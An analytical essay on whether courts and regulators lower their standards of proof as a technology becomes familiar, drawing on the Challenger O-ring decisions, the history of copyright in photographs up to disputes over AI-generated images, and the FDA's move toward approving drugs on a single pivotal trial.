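# Do institutions demand less proof of a technology once it becomes familiar?

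## When a lower standard of proof counts as erosion

Courts, regulators and certifying bodies often have to decide whether to trust a technology. A judge decides whether a computer's records are good evidence, a drug agency whether a medicine works, and an aviation authority whether an aircraft may carry passengers. The evidence each requires is its standard of proof. Lawyers use that phrase for how convincing the evidence has to be ("beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial), but it can also cover what sort of evidence counts, who has to supply it and who examines it.

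Institutions can have good reason to demand less proof of a technology they know well than of a new one. A regulator that has watched thousands of engines run for ten years knows things that no test bench could have shown, and repeating the original tests would waste money and delay useful machines. A lower demand is a warranted relaxation if evidence already gathered about the same system, in the same conditions, justifies it, and erosion if it does not. The two can be hard for people inside the institution to tell apart, because in both cases they have got used to the technology and nothing has gone wrong lately.

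### Five parts that can move separately

A standard of proof has five parts, and an institution can change one of them while leaving the others alone.

One part of a standard of proof is the burden, the duty to produce the evidence. Whoever bears it loses if nobody produces any. A presumption moves the burden, so if a court presumes that a computer was working properly, the party who doubts it has to show a fault. A second part is strength, or how sure the institution wants to be, whether that is "more likely than not" or a failure rate below one in a million. A third is the kind of evidence. A certifier may insist on laboratory tests, or it may accept service history, a record of past use that the maker offers as evidence of safety. A fourth is who examines the evidence. A regulator may use its own engineers, rely on an independent auditor, or let the maker's staff make findings on its behalf,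 which is called delegation. The last is the default, which determines, for example, whether an aircraft may fly when the evidence is inconclusive or nobody decides.

A change in one part of a standard is easy to miss when the other parts stay the same. An agency that used to run a test itself and now takes the maker's word has lowered its standard, even if it requires the same test report with the same pass mark. The parts can also move in opposite directions. If a regulator accepts less data than before but now has outsiders check it, it is not obvious that the standard has fallen.

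### The O-rings of the Space Shuttle

The best-known case of erosion is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch these rings, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, and NASA's rules required a working backup in case one part failed.

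The joint fell short on both counts. In a 1977 pressure test it opened slightly under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary ring. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the vehicle. A week before the next launch, NASA waived its backup requirement for the joint.

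When damaged rings turned up again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held at about three times the pressure of a firing motor. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 percent. Then, in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed. The backup ring also eroded, but it held. Thiokol's limit of 0.090 inch had assumed that the primary ring would seal, and that assumption had now failed in flight. Marshall placed a formal "launch constraint" on later flights, and its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint six times in a row. The next flight, Challenger's, went ahead without a waiver. Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking staff had marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later described as an error.

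The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence that repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damage and took it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that it was tolerable and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next shuttle returned safely, and the decision became a precedent for accepting the next round of damage.

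Vaughan disagrees with the Presidential Commission about how to judge the people involved. The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk because they "got away with it last time", and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this reading dominated later accounts. Vaughan found in the archives that people had mostly followed procedure. A waiver at NASA was a signed document issued after an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the charts for other shuttle parts because NASA's process called for it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the analyses used to clear earlier flights.

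Vaughan seems to have the stronger argument about rule-breaking, though not on every point. NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's managers in Houston about launch constraints, and those managers apparently never heard of this one. But even if everyone had obeyed every rule, the evidence would have been no better. An institution can erode its standard while following its own procedures, so a clean compliance record is little help in judging whether a relaxation was warranted.

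The layers of review did not help much either. Vaughan found that day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top, and outside safety inspectors depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

The burden of proof also shifted on the night before the Challenger launch. Forecasters expected freezing temperatures, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Marshall's managers objected strongly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe, the reverse of normal practice. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who presented the recommendation and then joined in reversing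 it, testified: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, is more sympathetic to Marshall. She points out that Thiokol's charts contradicted one another and fell below the quantitative standard NASA expected of any launch recommendation. Her criticism of the charts is fair, but it also shows why the five parts need separate attention. The demand for strong evidence had not weakened at all that night, but it now fell on the people who wanted to wait, and they had little data on such cold temperatures.

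### What a run of successes proves

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times and returned 24 times. It is possible to work out how much that showed.

Suppose that every flight carries the same chance *p* of losing the vehicle, and that one flight's outcome does not affect another's. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. So take the value of *p* at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

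(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and recommended it for *n* above 30.

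For 24 flights, the shortcut gives 12.5% and the exact solution is 11.7%. The shuttle's perfect record therefore ruled out only loss rates above about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight. The true rate could have been far lower, but 24 safe flights were too few to show that on their own. A vehicle with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster on each flight has a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely. If the risk is 1 in 25, the chance is still 38%.

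Before the Challenger accident, NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at 1 in 100,000, according to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper; analysis afterwards found about 1 in 100. To support the managers' figure from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken more than 33,000 years at the 1985 pace of nine flights a year. The failure-rate targets for systems that rely on aircraft software are even stricter than the managers' figure.

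Component tests and physical models may justify confidence that a flight record could not. Thiokol's tests were real evidence that a worn ring could hold pressure, but they also suggested that a cold ring might not move into the gap fast enough to seal. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 50°F it lost contact and had not regained it after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

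The rule of three also assumes that *p* stays the same, and on the shuttle it did not. From the tenth flight, NASA checked the joints between segments for leaks at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The Presidential Commission counted one damaged joint of this type in the first nine flights, and damage on more than half the missions after the change. Challenger's joints were at 31°F at launch, 22 degrees below the previous minimum, so the 24 earlier flights provided evidence only about warmer rings.

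On the eve of the launch, the managers missed a link between temperature and ring damage because they compared only the flights with heat-damaged rings. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. This count appears to cover only the joints between segments, the type that failed. The Commission's table also lists burning or heating at the nozzle joints on nine of the warmer flights, so cold was not the only cause of trouble. A record of safe returns would have hidden all of this. A long service history can also hide problems in an older machine, as it did on the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

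### Other reasons for a falling standard

Familiarity is only one reason why an institution might come to ask for less, and several others were at work on the shuttle.

The most respectable reason to demand less proof is that the institution has learned more about the technology. The space news site collectSPACE reported that NASA's safety office in Houston looked back over three decades and concluded that the shuttle had become ten times safer than on its first flight. NASA could well have been justified in demanding less proof in some cases over that period. The program's manager, John Shannon, added that there had been "no way to know at the time" how large the early risk was.

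Cost was a pressure on the shuttle's booster program from the start. Thiokol ranked last of four bidders on design, development and verification, and NASA chose it in 1973 largely because it was the cheapest. Caseload became a pressure later, as the launch rate rose. "We were just getting buried under all this stuff," a booster manager told Vaughan. Both pressures stemmed from a political choice. To get the program approved, NASA had assured Congress that the shuttle would more or less pay its own way, and the agency then had to compete for federal money on that promise. Competition between rivals in a market can also lead a firm or a regulator to drop a demand because another already has. Lobbying is most likely where the regulator and the regulated are separate bodies, and a firm can press for the removal of a rule that costs it money.

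These explanations leave different evidence. If learning drove a change, the data should be older than the change and come from the same conditions. If caseload drove it, demands should drop when the queue grows, whatever the safety record. Lobbying involves a petitioner who stands to gain, and political choice usually leaves a statute or a budget. Familiarity is harder to detect because it tends to proceed by small steps, each relying on the one before, and there may be no moment when anybody decided to lower the standard. It can also be mixed with other causes, even in the textbook case. In Vaughan's own account, cost and schedule pressure explains why the engineers kept finding the damage acceptable.

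For each case, it helps to know what the institution demanded first, what it demands now, who asked for the change and what evidence supported it. It then helps to know what happened afterward and whether the institution reversed course. Outcomes are weaker evidence than they look, because a sound decision can precede an accident and a reckless one can easily be followed by 24 flights without one. People also tend to stop watching reversals too soon. NASA made many safety changes after Challenger, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing. Vaughan recounts that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and the official investigation concluded that the agency had never fixed the causes of the earlier disaster.

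### Cases that people pick because they ended badly

People study Challenger because it ended in disaster, which limits what they can learn from it. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that repeated success changes what decision-makers believe about the odds of failure, and that engineers and managers keep "fine-tuning" a system until a serious failure stops them. This may describe the shuttle well, but one failure cannot show how often fine-tuning stops in time or simply makes a safe system cheaper. Governments do not set up commissions to investigate relaxed standards that worked. Cases chosen because a standard fell can help explain how that happens, but they cannot show that it usually does.

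Vaughan saw the difficulty and looked for a contrary case in American air traffic control, which, like NASA, ran for decades on too little money and too few staff but avoided catastrophes of NASA's kind. Controllers had a union, settled disagreements on the spot, and from the 1990s had a legal right to a say in the design of new equipment. When a badly planned merger of radar facilities near Boston raised the risk, the controllers reorganised the room and the work themselves. The comparison is useful, but the two organisations differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from it which difference mattered. It also predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people.

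Institutions can also demand more of a technology after it becomes familiar. The United States had used commercial nuclear power for two decades when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then set stricter requirements for plant owners on operator training, control-room design and emergency planning.

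## Photographs in American copyright law

The written rule on copyright in photographs has hardly changed in the United States since 1884, but the proof that courts ask for has almost disappeared. This makes it a natural case for studying the effects of familiarity. Unlike with the Space Shuttle, nobody dies when a court accepts a weak claim, so no disaster forces judges to look again. When a court gets it wrong, someone usually has to pay for copying a picture that should have been free to use.

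The Constitution allows Congress to give "authors" exclusive rights in their "writings" for a limited time. Congress added photographs to the protected works in 1865, but many people doubted that a photograph had an author. *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* (Farley, 2004) reports that the first courts to rule refused protection because they saw a photograph as the product of light and a machine. Meanwhile, other courts welcomed photographs as evidence for the same reason. One court could not conceive of "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". Criminal courts later extended this trust in machines to computers.

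### Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a celebrity portraitist in New York, photographed Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed 85,000 copies of one of the pictures, "Oscar Wilde No. 18", for shops to use as trade cards advertising goods such as hats and cigars. Sarony sued and won $610. The company appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that Congress had no power to protect photographs.

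The company wrote in its brief that "the true author is the sun" (quoted in Adian, 2022, *Merging Photography's Copyright*). It accepted that the chemicals and the camera might deserve patents, but argued that the rest of the process was "merely mechanical" because the operator only transferred to a plate the likeness of something that already existed. It also argued that the great merit of a photograph was its accuracy, which left no room for originality.

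In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, Justice Samuel Miller wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "writings" had never meant only books, since Congress had protected maps and charts from 1790, so a photograph could qualify if it gave visible form to its author's ideas. He conceded that the printer's argument "may be true" of the ordinary production of a photograph, and added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." Sarony won because the trial court had found that this picture came from his "own original mental conception". He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression on Wilde's face.

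Miller also explained why the Court wanted proof of these facts. An inventor had to satisfy the Commissioner of Patents that an invention was new and useful before receiving a patent, and a court could reopen the question later. Someone who wanted a copyright in 1884 only had to deposit two copies of the work and its title page with the Librarian of Congress. Since nobody had examined the claim beforehand, it was "much more important" for an author who sued to prove originality than for a patent holder. The photographer therefore had the burden of proving how this particular picture came about.

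### How the proof fell away

In *Bolles v. Outing* (1897), a federal appeals court protected a photograph of a yacht under sail. A photographer cannot arrange the sky and the sea as Sarony arranged his studio, so the court credited the photographer with selecting and using the best effects of light, cloud and water. This was a sensible extension, but a claim to have selected something is easier to make and harder to check than a claim to have arranged it. Farley notes that later judges repeated the list of Sarony's actions almost word for word when they wanted to find an author. In 1916 a New York court wrote of a street scene that it "undoubtedly requires originality to determine just when to take the photograph", which implies that anyone who presses the shutter has proved originality.

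*Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903) concerned circus advertisements, but it did more than any photography case to lower the standard for copyright protection. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes warned that it would be a "dangerous undertaking" for people trained only in law to judge the worth of pictures. He also thought that a person's work, even handwriting, always contains something unique.

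In *Jewelers' Circular* (1921), a dispute over illustrations in a jewellery trade publication, Judge Learned Hand wrote that even the simplest photograph showed "the personal influence of the author". He called the idea that the Constitution might exclude some photographs from copyright "overstrained". He also reported finding no decision since 1909, when Congress rewrote the Copyright Act, that denied a photograph protection.

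Abraham Zapruder took a home movie camera to see President Kennedy's motorcade and unexpectedly recorded the assassination. In *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* (1968), a court found authorship in his choice of camera, film, lens, place and time, and protected the frames. It noted that most commentators by then thought any photograph could have a copyright. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2000), a case about advertising pictures of a vodka bottle, a federal appeals court concluded that "even the slightest artistic touch" was enough.

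*Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaiser, Song and Frankel, 2025) describes what this test has come to mean. In one case, a dentist, Dr. Pohl, sued over before-and-after pictures of a patient's teeth. The trial judge found that the pictures had taken five minutes and lacked any creativity. In 2019 an appeals court reversed the ruling, crediting Pohl with choosing a camera, moving in close, telling the patient to look at the lens and photographing her with a smile. Kaiser and colleagues ask whether leaving the lights on should have counted too. In *Cruz v. Cox Media* (2020), a man out walking with his girlfriend photographed an arrest on his iPhone, and his choice of when to take the picture was original enough. When a wedding guest sued over a quick phone picture of Donald Trump, the defendant did not even question its originality.

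*Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999) is the well-known exception. A federal court in New York refused copyright in photographs of paintings and other flat artworks that were already in the public domain. The photographers had worked hard to copy the works exactly, without adding anything of their own. The judge also feared that protection would give a "weapon for harassment" to people who wanted to monopolise public-domain works. Two years later another judge in the same district refused protection to photographs of common Chinese dishes, because their owner could have controlled the market for printing menus. Both judges considered what the owner could do with the right before deciding whether to grant it. Courts may be more willing to ask for proof when they can see who would be harmed by a mistake.

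### Did judges simply get used to cameras?

Hand's count of earlier decisions is the best evidence that familiarity played a part. It resembles the way precedents accumulated for the shuttle's O-rings. The Supreme Court has never said since 1884 that photographers no longer need to prove originality. It has never overruled *Burrow-Giles*, and in 1991 it called that decision's originality requirement the "touchstone" of copyright.

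Holmes's reason in *Bleistein*, however, would hold even if cameras were new. Judges who demand artistry will tend to reward the art they like, which is a good argument against asking whether a photograph is beautiful. The findings in Sarony's case had covered beauty and included the description "harmonious, characteristic, and graceful picture". But a judge can find out what a photographer did without having any taste in pictures. *Bleistein* justified no longer requiring evidence of artistic merit, and later courts seem to have treated it as permission to require almost no evidence at all.

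From the start, courts were under economic pressure to protect photographs. Farley thinks the booming market in photographs and growing piracy made the result in *Burrow-Giles* almost a foregone conclusion. This pressure may explain why the Court protected photographs at all. It explains less well why later courts asked for so little evidence, since the Court had protected the industry's best work while still demanding proof.

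The original standard was also weaker in practice than the opinion makes it appear. Sarony did not work the camera. According to Adian, he boasted of knowing nothing about the mechanics or chemistry of photography, and after posing and lighting his subject he would often gaze out of the window while an assistant exposed the plate. He did not choose Wilde's clothes either. Wilde arrived in the velvet jacket and silk knee breeches he wore for his lectures, yet the trial court credited Sarony with selecting the costume. Farley points out that this finding's wording also appears in Sarony's brief, although the brief may have been quoting the finding.

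The assistant's role matters less than the finding about the costume. The Supreme Court quoted with approval an English judge who thought the author of a photograph was the person who had "superintended the arrangement", and Sarony had apparently done that. But the finding about the costume seems to have been partly wrong, and nobody corrected it. If the model case for strict proof contained an unchecked error of this kind, standards of proof have fallen less since then than the opinions alone suggest.

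The relaxation is still hard to justify. A century of experience can show that photographers often make creative choices, but not that a particular snapshot involved any. Smartphones also set focus and exposure automatically, so their owners make fewer of the choices for which courts once gave credit. Adian estimates that people would take more than a trillion photographs in 2022. If anything, courts have more reason to ask what the photographer contributed now than they did in Sarony's day.

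Miller's own reason for demanding proof in court is somewhat weaker now, however, because the U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and may register only material that qualifies. This is a real check that did not exist in 1884, but the Office relies on what applicants submit and tell it. Registration also gives the owner a presumption that the copyright is valid. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that many plaintiffs rely on this presumption and never explain what was original about their picture. Courts can thus end up treating the Office's examination as a reason not to ask for proof of originality.

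Courts have also moved part of the scrutiny to a later stage. The photographer in *Ets-Hokin* established that his vodka pictures could be copyrighted, but in 2003 he lost his claim against Skyy, whose new pictures closely resembled his. The appeals court thought there were "not very many" ways to take an advertising photograph of a blue bottle, so he had only a "thin" copyright, which covered little beyond direct copying. This limits the damage from easy acceptance, but only for defendants who can afford to litigate that far. As Kaiser and colleagues observe, putting off the question raises the cost of a lawsuit and encourages people to settle early.

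### The dispute over near-automatic protection

Adian shows how uncertain the evidence becomes when nobody has to produce it early. In 2006 Mannie Garcia, a photographer for the Associated Press, took a picture of Barack Obama that the artist Shepard Fairey later turned into the "Hope" poster. In the lawsuit that followed, the AP said Garcia had waited patiently for the right moment and positioned himself to catch Obama against the flag. Fairey said Garcia had simply "snapped" the picture. Garcia had not at first recognised the image as his own, and he estimated he had taken a thousand pictures that day. The parties settled, so no court had to decide which account was right.

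Several legal scholars think courts have become too willing to protect photographs. Eva Subotnik (2011) described "near-presumptive copyright protection" for photographs and argued against it. Rebecca Tushnet (2012) found "almost no lower bound" on what qualifies, and complained that the features judges credit as original often "simply indicate that it is a photograph". Justin Hughes (2012) argued that courts had distorted the idea of originality to accommodate photography.

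These critics disagree about the remedy. Adian reads Hughes as nearly rejecting copyright in photographs, and Tushnet as wanting to narrow it to a right against plain reproduction. Adian proposes using the existing doctrine of merger, under which nobody can own an expression that is inseparable from the idea behind it. A judge could use merger to refuse protection to a routine picture without judging whether it was any good, which would respect Holmes's warning.

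Terry Kogan took the other side in 2015, arguing that broad protection was both correct as law and desirable as policy. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Kogan (2019) argued that an appeals court had given too little protection to a photograph by Rentmeester, who was suing Nike. In Kogan's view, copyright should cover both the scene a photographer stages and the choices the photographer makes with the camera before taking the picture.

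Kogan is persuasive about staged photographs, where someone can point to what the photographer did. The argument is much harder to extend to the man who photographed an arrest on his way down the street. Still, critics tend to overlook that a stricter rule would probably hurt news photographers most, because they make their choices in a fraction of a second and keep no record of them. Garcia may have composed his picture of Obama with great skill and then forgotten it.

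### The strict question returns with AI

People seeking copyright in AI-generated images face questions that photographers have not seriously had to answer for decades. In 2019 the Copyright Office refused to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had submitted as "created autonomously by machine". Thaler sued, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

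At the hearing, Thaler's lawyer argued that Thaler was the author because the picture would not have existed without him. The judges asked about a printer that jams and smears ink into an interesting pattern. Under Thaler's theory, the person who pressed "print" would own the result. The court did not decide this because it held that Thaler had waived the claim that he was the author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This appears to settle that an AI system cannot be an author, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), but it leaves open how much a human user has to contribute. Neither the courts nor the Office has drawn a clear line, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm.

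The Office's general position is that people who use AI as a tool can own what they contributed to the work. It set this out in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. By then the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material. It expects applicants to disclaim that material if there is more than a trivial amount.

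Jason Allen refused to exclude AI-generated material from his copyright claim. He used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and then edited the picture with other software. The Copyright Office would register his edits but not the underlying image, and Allen sued in September 2024. In his motion for judgment, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen relies on *Burrow-Giles*, arguing that Sarony was an author even though he used a machine and human assistants, because he made the creative decisions. Allen had revised and entered prompts at least 624 times.

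The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) accepts that an author may make a work with a machine rather than by hand. But it compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the painter decides how to express them.

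The Office cites Midjourney's own instructions as evidence that the system worked in this way. In them, the company warned users that the system fills in at random whatever a prompt leaves out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. Nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts had any effect on how Midjourney handled the last one. The Office therefore treats the long series of attempts as a sign of how little control Allen had. It also points out that Allen never handed over the prompts.

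The comparison with a commissioned painter is reasonable, but the law on commissions is less clear-cut than the Office suggests. Kaiser and colleagues cite a 1999 ruling that a man who directed a camera crew at the wreck of the *Titanic* was the sole author of the footage. In another case, a comic-book artist drew characters from a writer's verbal descriptions, and the court treated the characters as joint work. Judges also tend to be more receptive to photographers who describe many failed attempts, usually taking persistence as evidence that the photographer had something in mind.

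The two groups also face different presumptions in court. A photographer with a registration has a presumption in his favour, while Allen has to overcome a presumption that the agency acted lawfully, and the court defers to the agency's findings of fact. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), the case was still before the federal court in Colorado in July 2026. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

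Some defenders of AI art conclude from this contrast that the Copyright Office is too strict. Kaiser and colleagues think instead that the photography cases are too lenient. They imagine that after a long session Sarony sits down in the armchair and Wilde takes a picture without thinking. Wilde has not arranged the room or the light, or chosen the camera settings. Under the Office's approach to AI he would get no protection, like someone who typed a prompt, but under the modern photography cases he would almost certainly own the copyright.

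They propose asking of any picture whether the person's choices led foreseeably to what is expressive in it. Someone who crouches by a river for days to photograph a jumping fish would pass this test, but someone who happened to press the button at the right moment would not. They would also make plaintiffs say at the start of a lawsuit which creative choices they are claiming, as patent and trade secret plaintiffs already must.

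Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that the law could also become consistent by giving AI images the same thin protection as snapshots. An owner could then stop others from copying the exact image but not from making a similar one. They worry that even weak rights can stifle creative work when there are so many of them. Their foreseeability test is closer to what the Court asked of Sarony and applies to both technologies, but judges would often have to take the photographer's word for what he foresaw.

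The strict treatment of AI images could be partly a reaction to their novelty. It could also reflect a real difference in control, and the Office's argument suggests a way to test for one. The Office limits its case against Allen to the version of Midjourney he used, and sets aside newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. A user who showed that each instruction changed the intended part of a picture and left the rest alone would have evidence much like Sarony's. If the Office began to accept such images after examining that evidence, the more lenient treatment would be warranted.

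## Evidence for new drugs at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Congress and the agency raised the standard of proof for new drugs in steps between 1906 and 1962, and they have been loosening it since the 1980s. Familiarity is more limited here than it was with shuttle boosters or cameras, because a new molecule usually has no record of use. The FDA's reviewers know a great deal about clinical trials and earlier medicines, but that experience can justify asking for less proof only if it helps them judge the new molecule's chances of success.

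### From accurate labels to controlled trials

Federal law in 1906 required little more than accurate labels. Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962 (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). Both requirements followed disasters. In 1937 about 100 Americans died after taking an antibacterial syrup made with a poisonous solvent. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States.

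The 1962 law also required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period, normally 60 days.

The FDA then had to apply the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years and believed that they worked. By 1984 the agency had classified more than 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products as not effective. Long use had been a poor substitute for trials, probably because patients often get better on their own, and their doctors cannot tell whether the drug was responsible.

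The 1962 law therefore requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations". *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026) quotes the same phrase from the current statute. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Ideally, they assign patients to the two groups at random, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. The FDA usually read the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, because a second trial guards against a result caused by chance or by a flaw peculiar to the first. Since the number two was the agency's own interpretation, it could make exceptions.

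### How the exceptions became ordinary

Much of the FDA's early flexibility on evidence was for patients who could not wait for the usual proof. In 1988, with AIDS killing thousands of Americans a year and activists demanding access to experimental drugs, the FDA issued a rule that instructed reviewers to use broad judgment on drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that researchers think is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company has to confirm the benefit afterwards.

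The FDA still gives the same reason for flexibility, which is that some extra uncertainty may be worth accepting if the alternative is to reject or delay a treatment that works. That judgment has little to do with familiarity. It concerns how much risk very sick people may take, and it can be right even when nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

In 1997 Congress went further, allowing the FDA to approve a drug for any disease, grave or mild, on "one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence" if the science supported it. According to Narayan and colleagues, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 reinforced and widened this flexibility.

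Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, examined the 273 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1995–97, 2005–07 and 2015–17, for 339 medical uses. They used the agency's own reviews to identify the 795 "pivotal" trials on which these approvals rested. The share of approvals that rested on at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in the first period to 60.3% in the second and 52.8% in the third.

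The trials improved in some ways. The median pivotal trial grew from 277 patients to 467, and from 11 weeks to 24. But the share of approvals that rested only on trials without a comparison group rose from 4% to 17%.

Zhang and colleagues then separated out the drugs that had gone through any of four special programs for serious conditions, including accelerated approval. Outside the programs, the standard of evidence held up well. The share of pivotal trials that were randomised was 96.1% in the 1990s and 97.6% in 2015–17, and the median number of patients behind an approval more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740. The share of approvals with at least two trials fell from 82.7% to 74.4%, but with samples of this size that could easily be chance. Inside the programs, the share with at least two trials fell from 75.0% to 38.1%, and the share of trials that were randomised fell from 80.9% to 67.2%.

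The special programs therefore account for most of the decline, mainly because the FDA accepted a single trial within them far more often than it had twenty years earlier. The share of new drugs in at least one program also rose, from 34.6% to 64.2%, but this had a smaller effect. If approvals inside and outside the programs had each kept their 1990s two-trial rates, the shift would have lowered the overall rate only from 80.6% to about 78%.

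Cancer drugs and rare-disease drugs also each made up a growing share of approvals, and a company may struggle to find enough patients with a rare disease for two trials. But 67 of the 70 special-program drugs in 2015–17 had Priority Review, which speeds up the FDA's own work and does not in itself excuse a company from producing evidence. The FDA may have grown used to making exceptions, and if familiarity affected drug approval, this is the most likely way it did so.

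Narayan and colleagues extended the count of trials per approval to every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024. They identified the trials from FDA documents and took details of 6,763 associated studies from a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The average number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. The share of drugs with three or more trials fell from 59.1% to 5.6% over the same period, and 69.4% of the drugs approved in 2024 had only one.

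These figures are not directly comparable with Zhang's series, because Narayan and colleagues also counted closely related studies that the FDA cited in its reasoning. This difference helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found a median of one pivotal trial per approval in 2015–17, while Narayan and colleagues found an average of 3.41. Narayan and colleagues also note that the recent counts may be too low, because companies had up to seven years to register studies of the 2016 drugs but only months for those of 2024. They add that the pandemic disrupted the middle of the period and that registry entries are not peer reviewed.

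The yearly averages also look less reliable than the overall trend. Narayan and colleagues attribute a jump to 2.49 in 2023 to a single diabetes drug with nine trials, and calculate 1.85 without it. But one drug could not move the average that far among the 55 that the FDA's drug centre approved that year. The fall in drugs with three or more trials is too large for such problems to explain. Narayan and colleagues say they have not shown that it puts anyone at greater risk.

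### One trial as the default

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would by default ask for one trial plus confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The announcement changed what companies should expect from the agency without changing the law.

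They argue that the number of trials is a crude guide to the quality of evidence. A company that compares its drug with an outdated treatment, or writes its statistical plan after seeing the data, can get the wrong answer in several trials in a row. Reviewers with only one trial to read could examine it more closely. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They also think biologists now understand drugs well enough to have other ways to check whether a drug works, such as measuring whether it hits its target in the body.

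The strength of this last argument depends on how likely a useless drug is to pass by luck. Researchers commonly set a trial's significance level so that this chance is 2.5%, or 250 in 10,000. If the drug has to pass two independent trials, the chance is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary give both figures.

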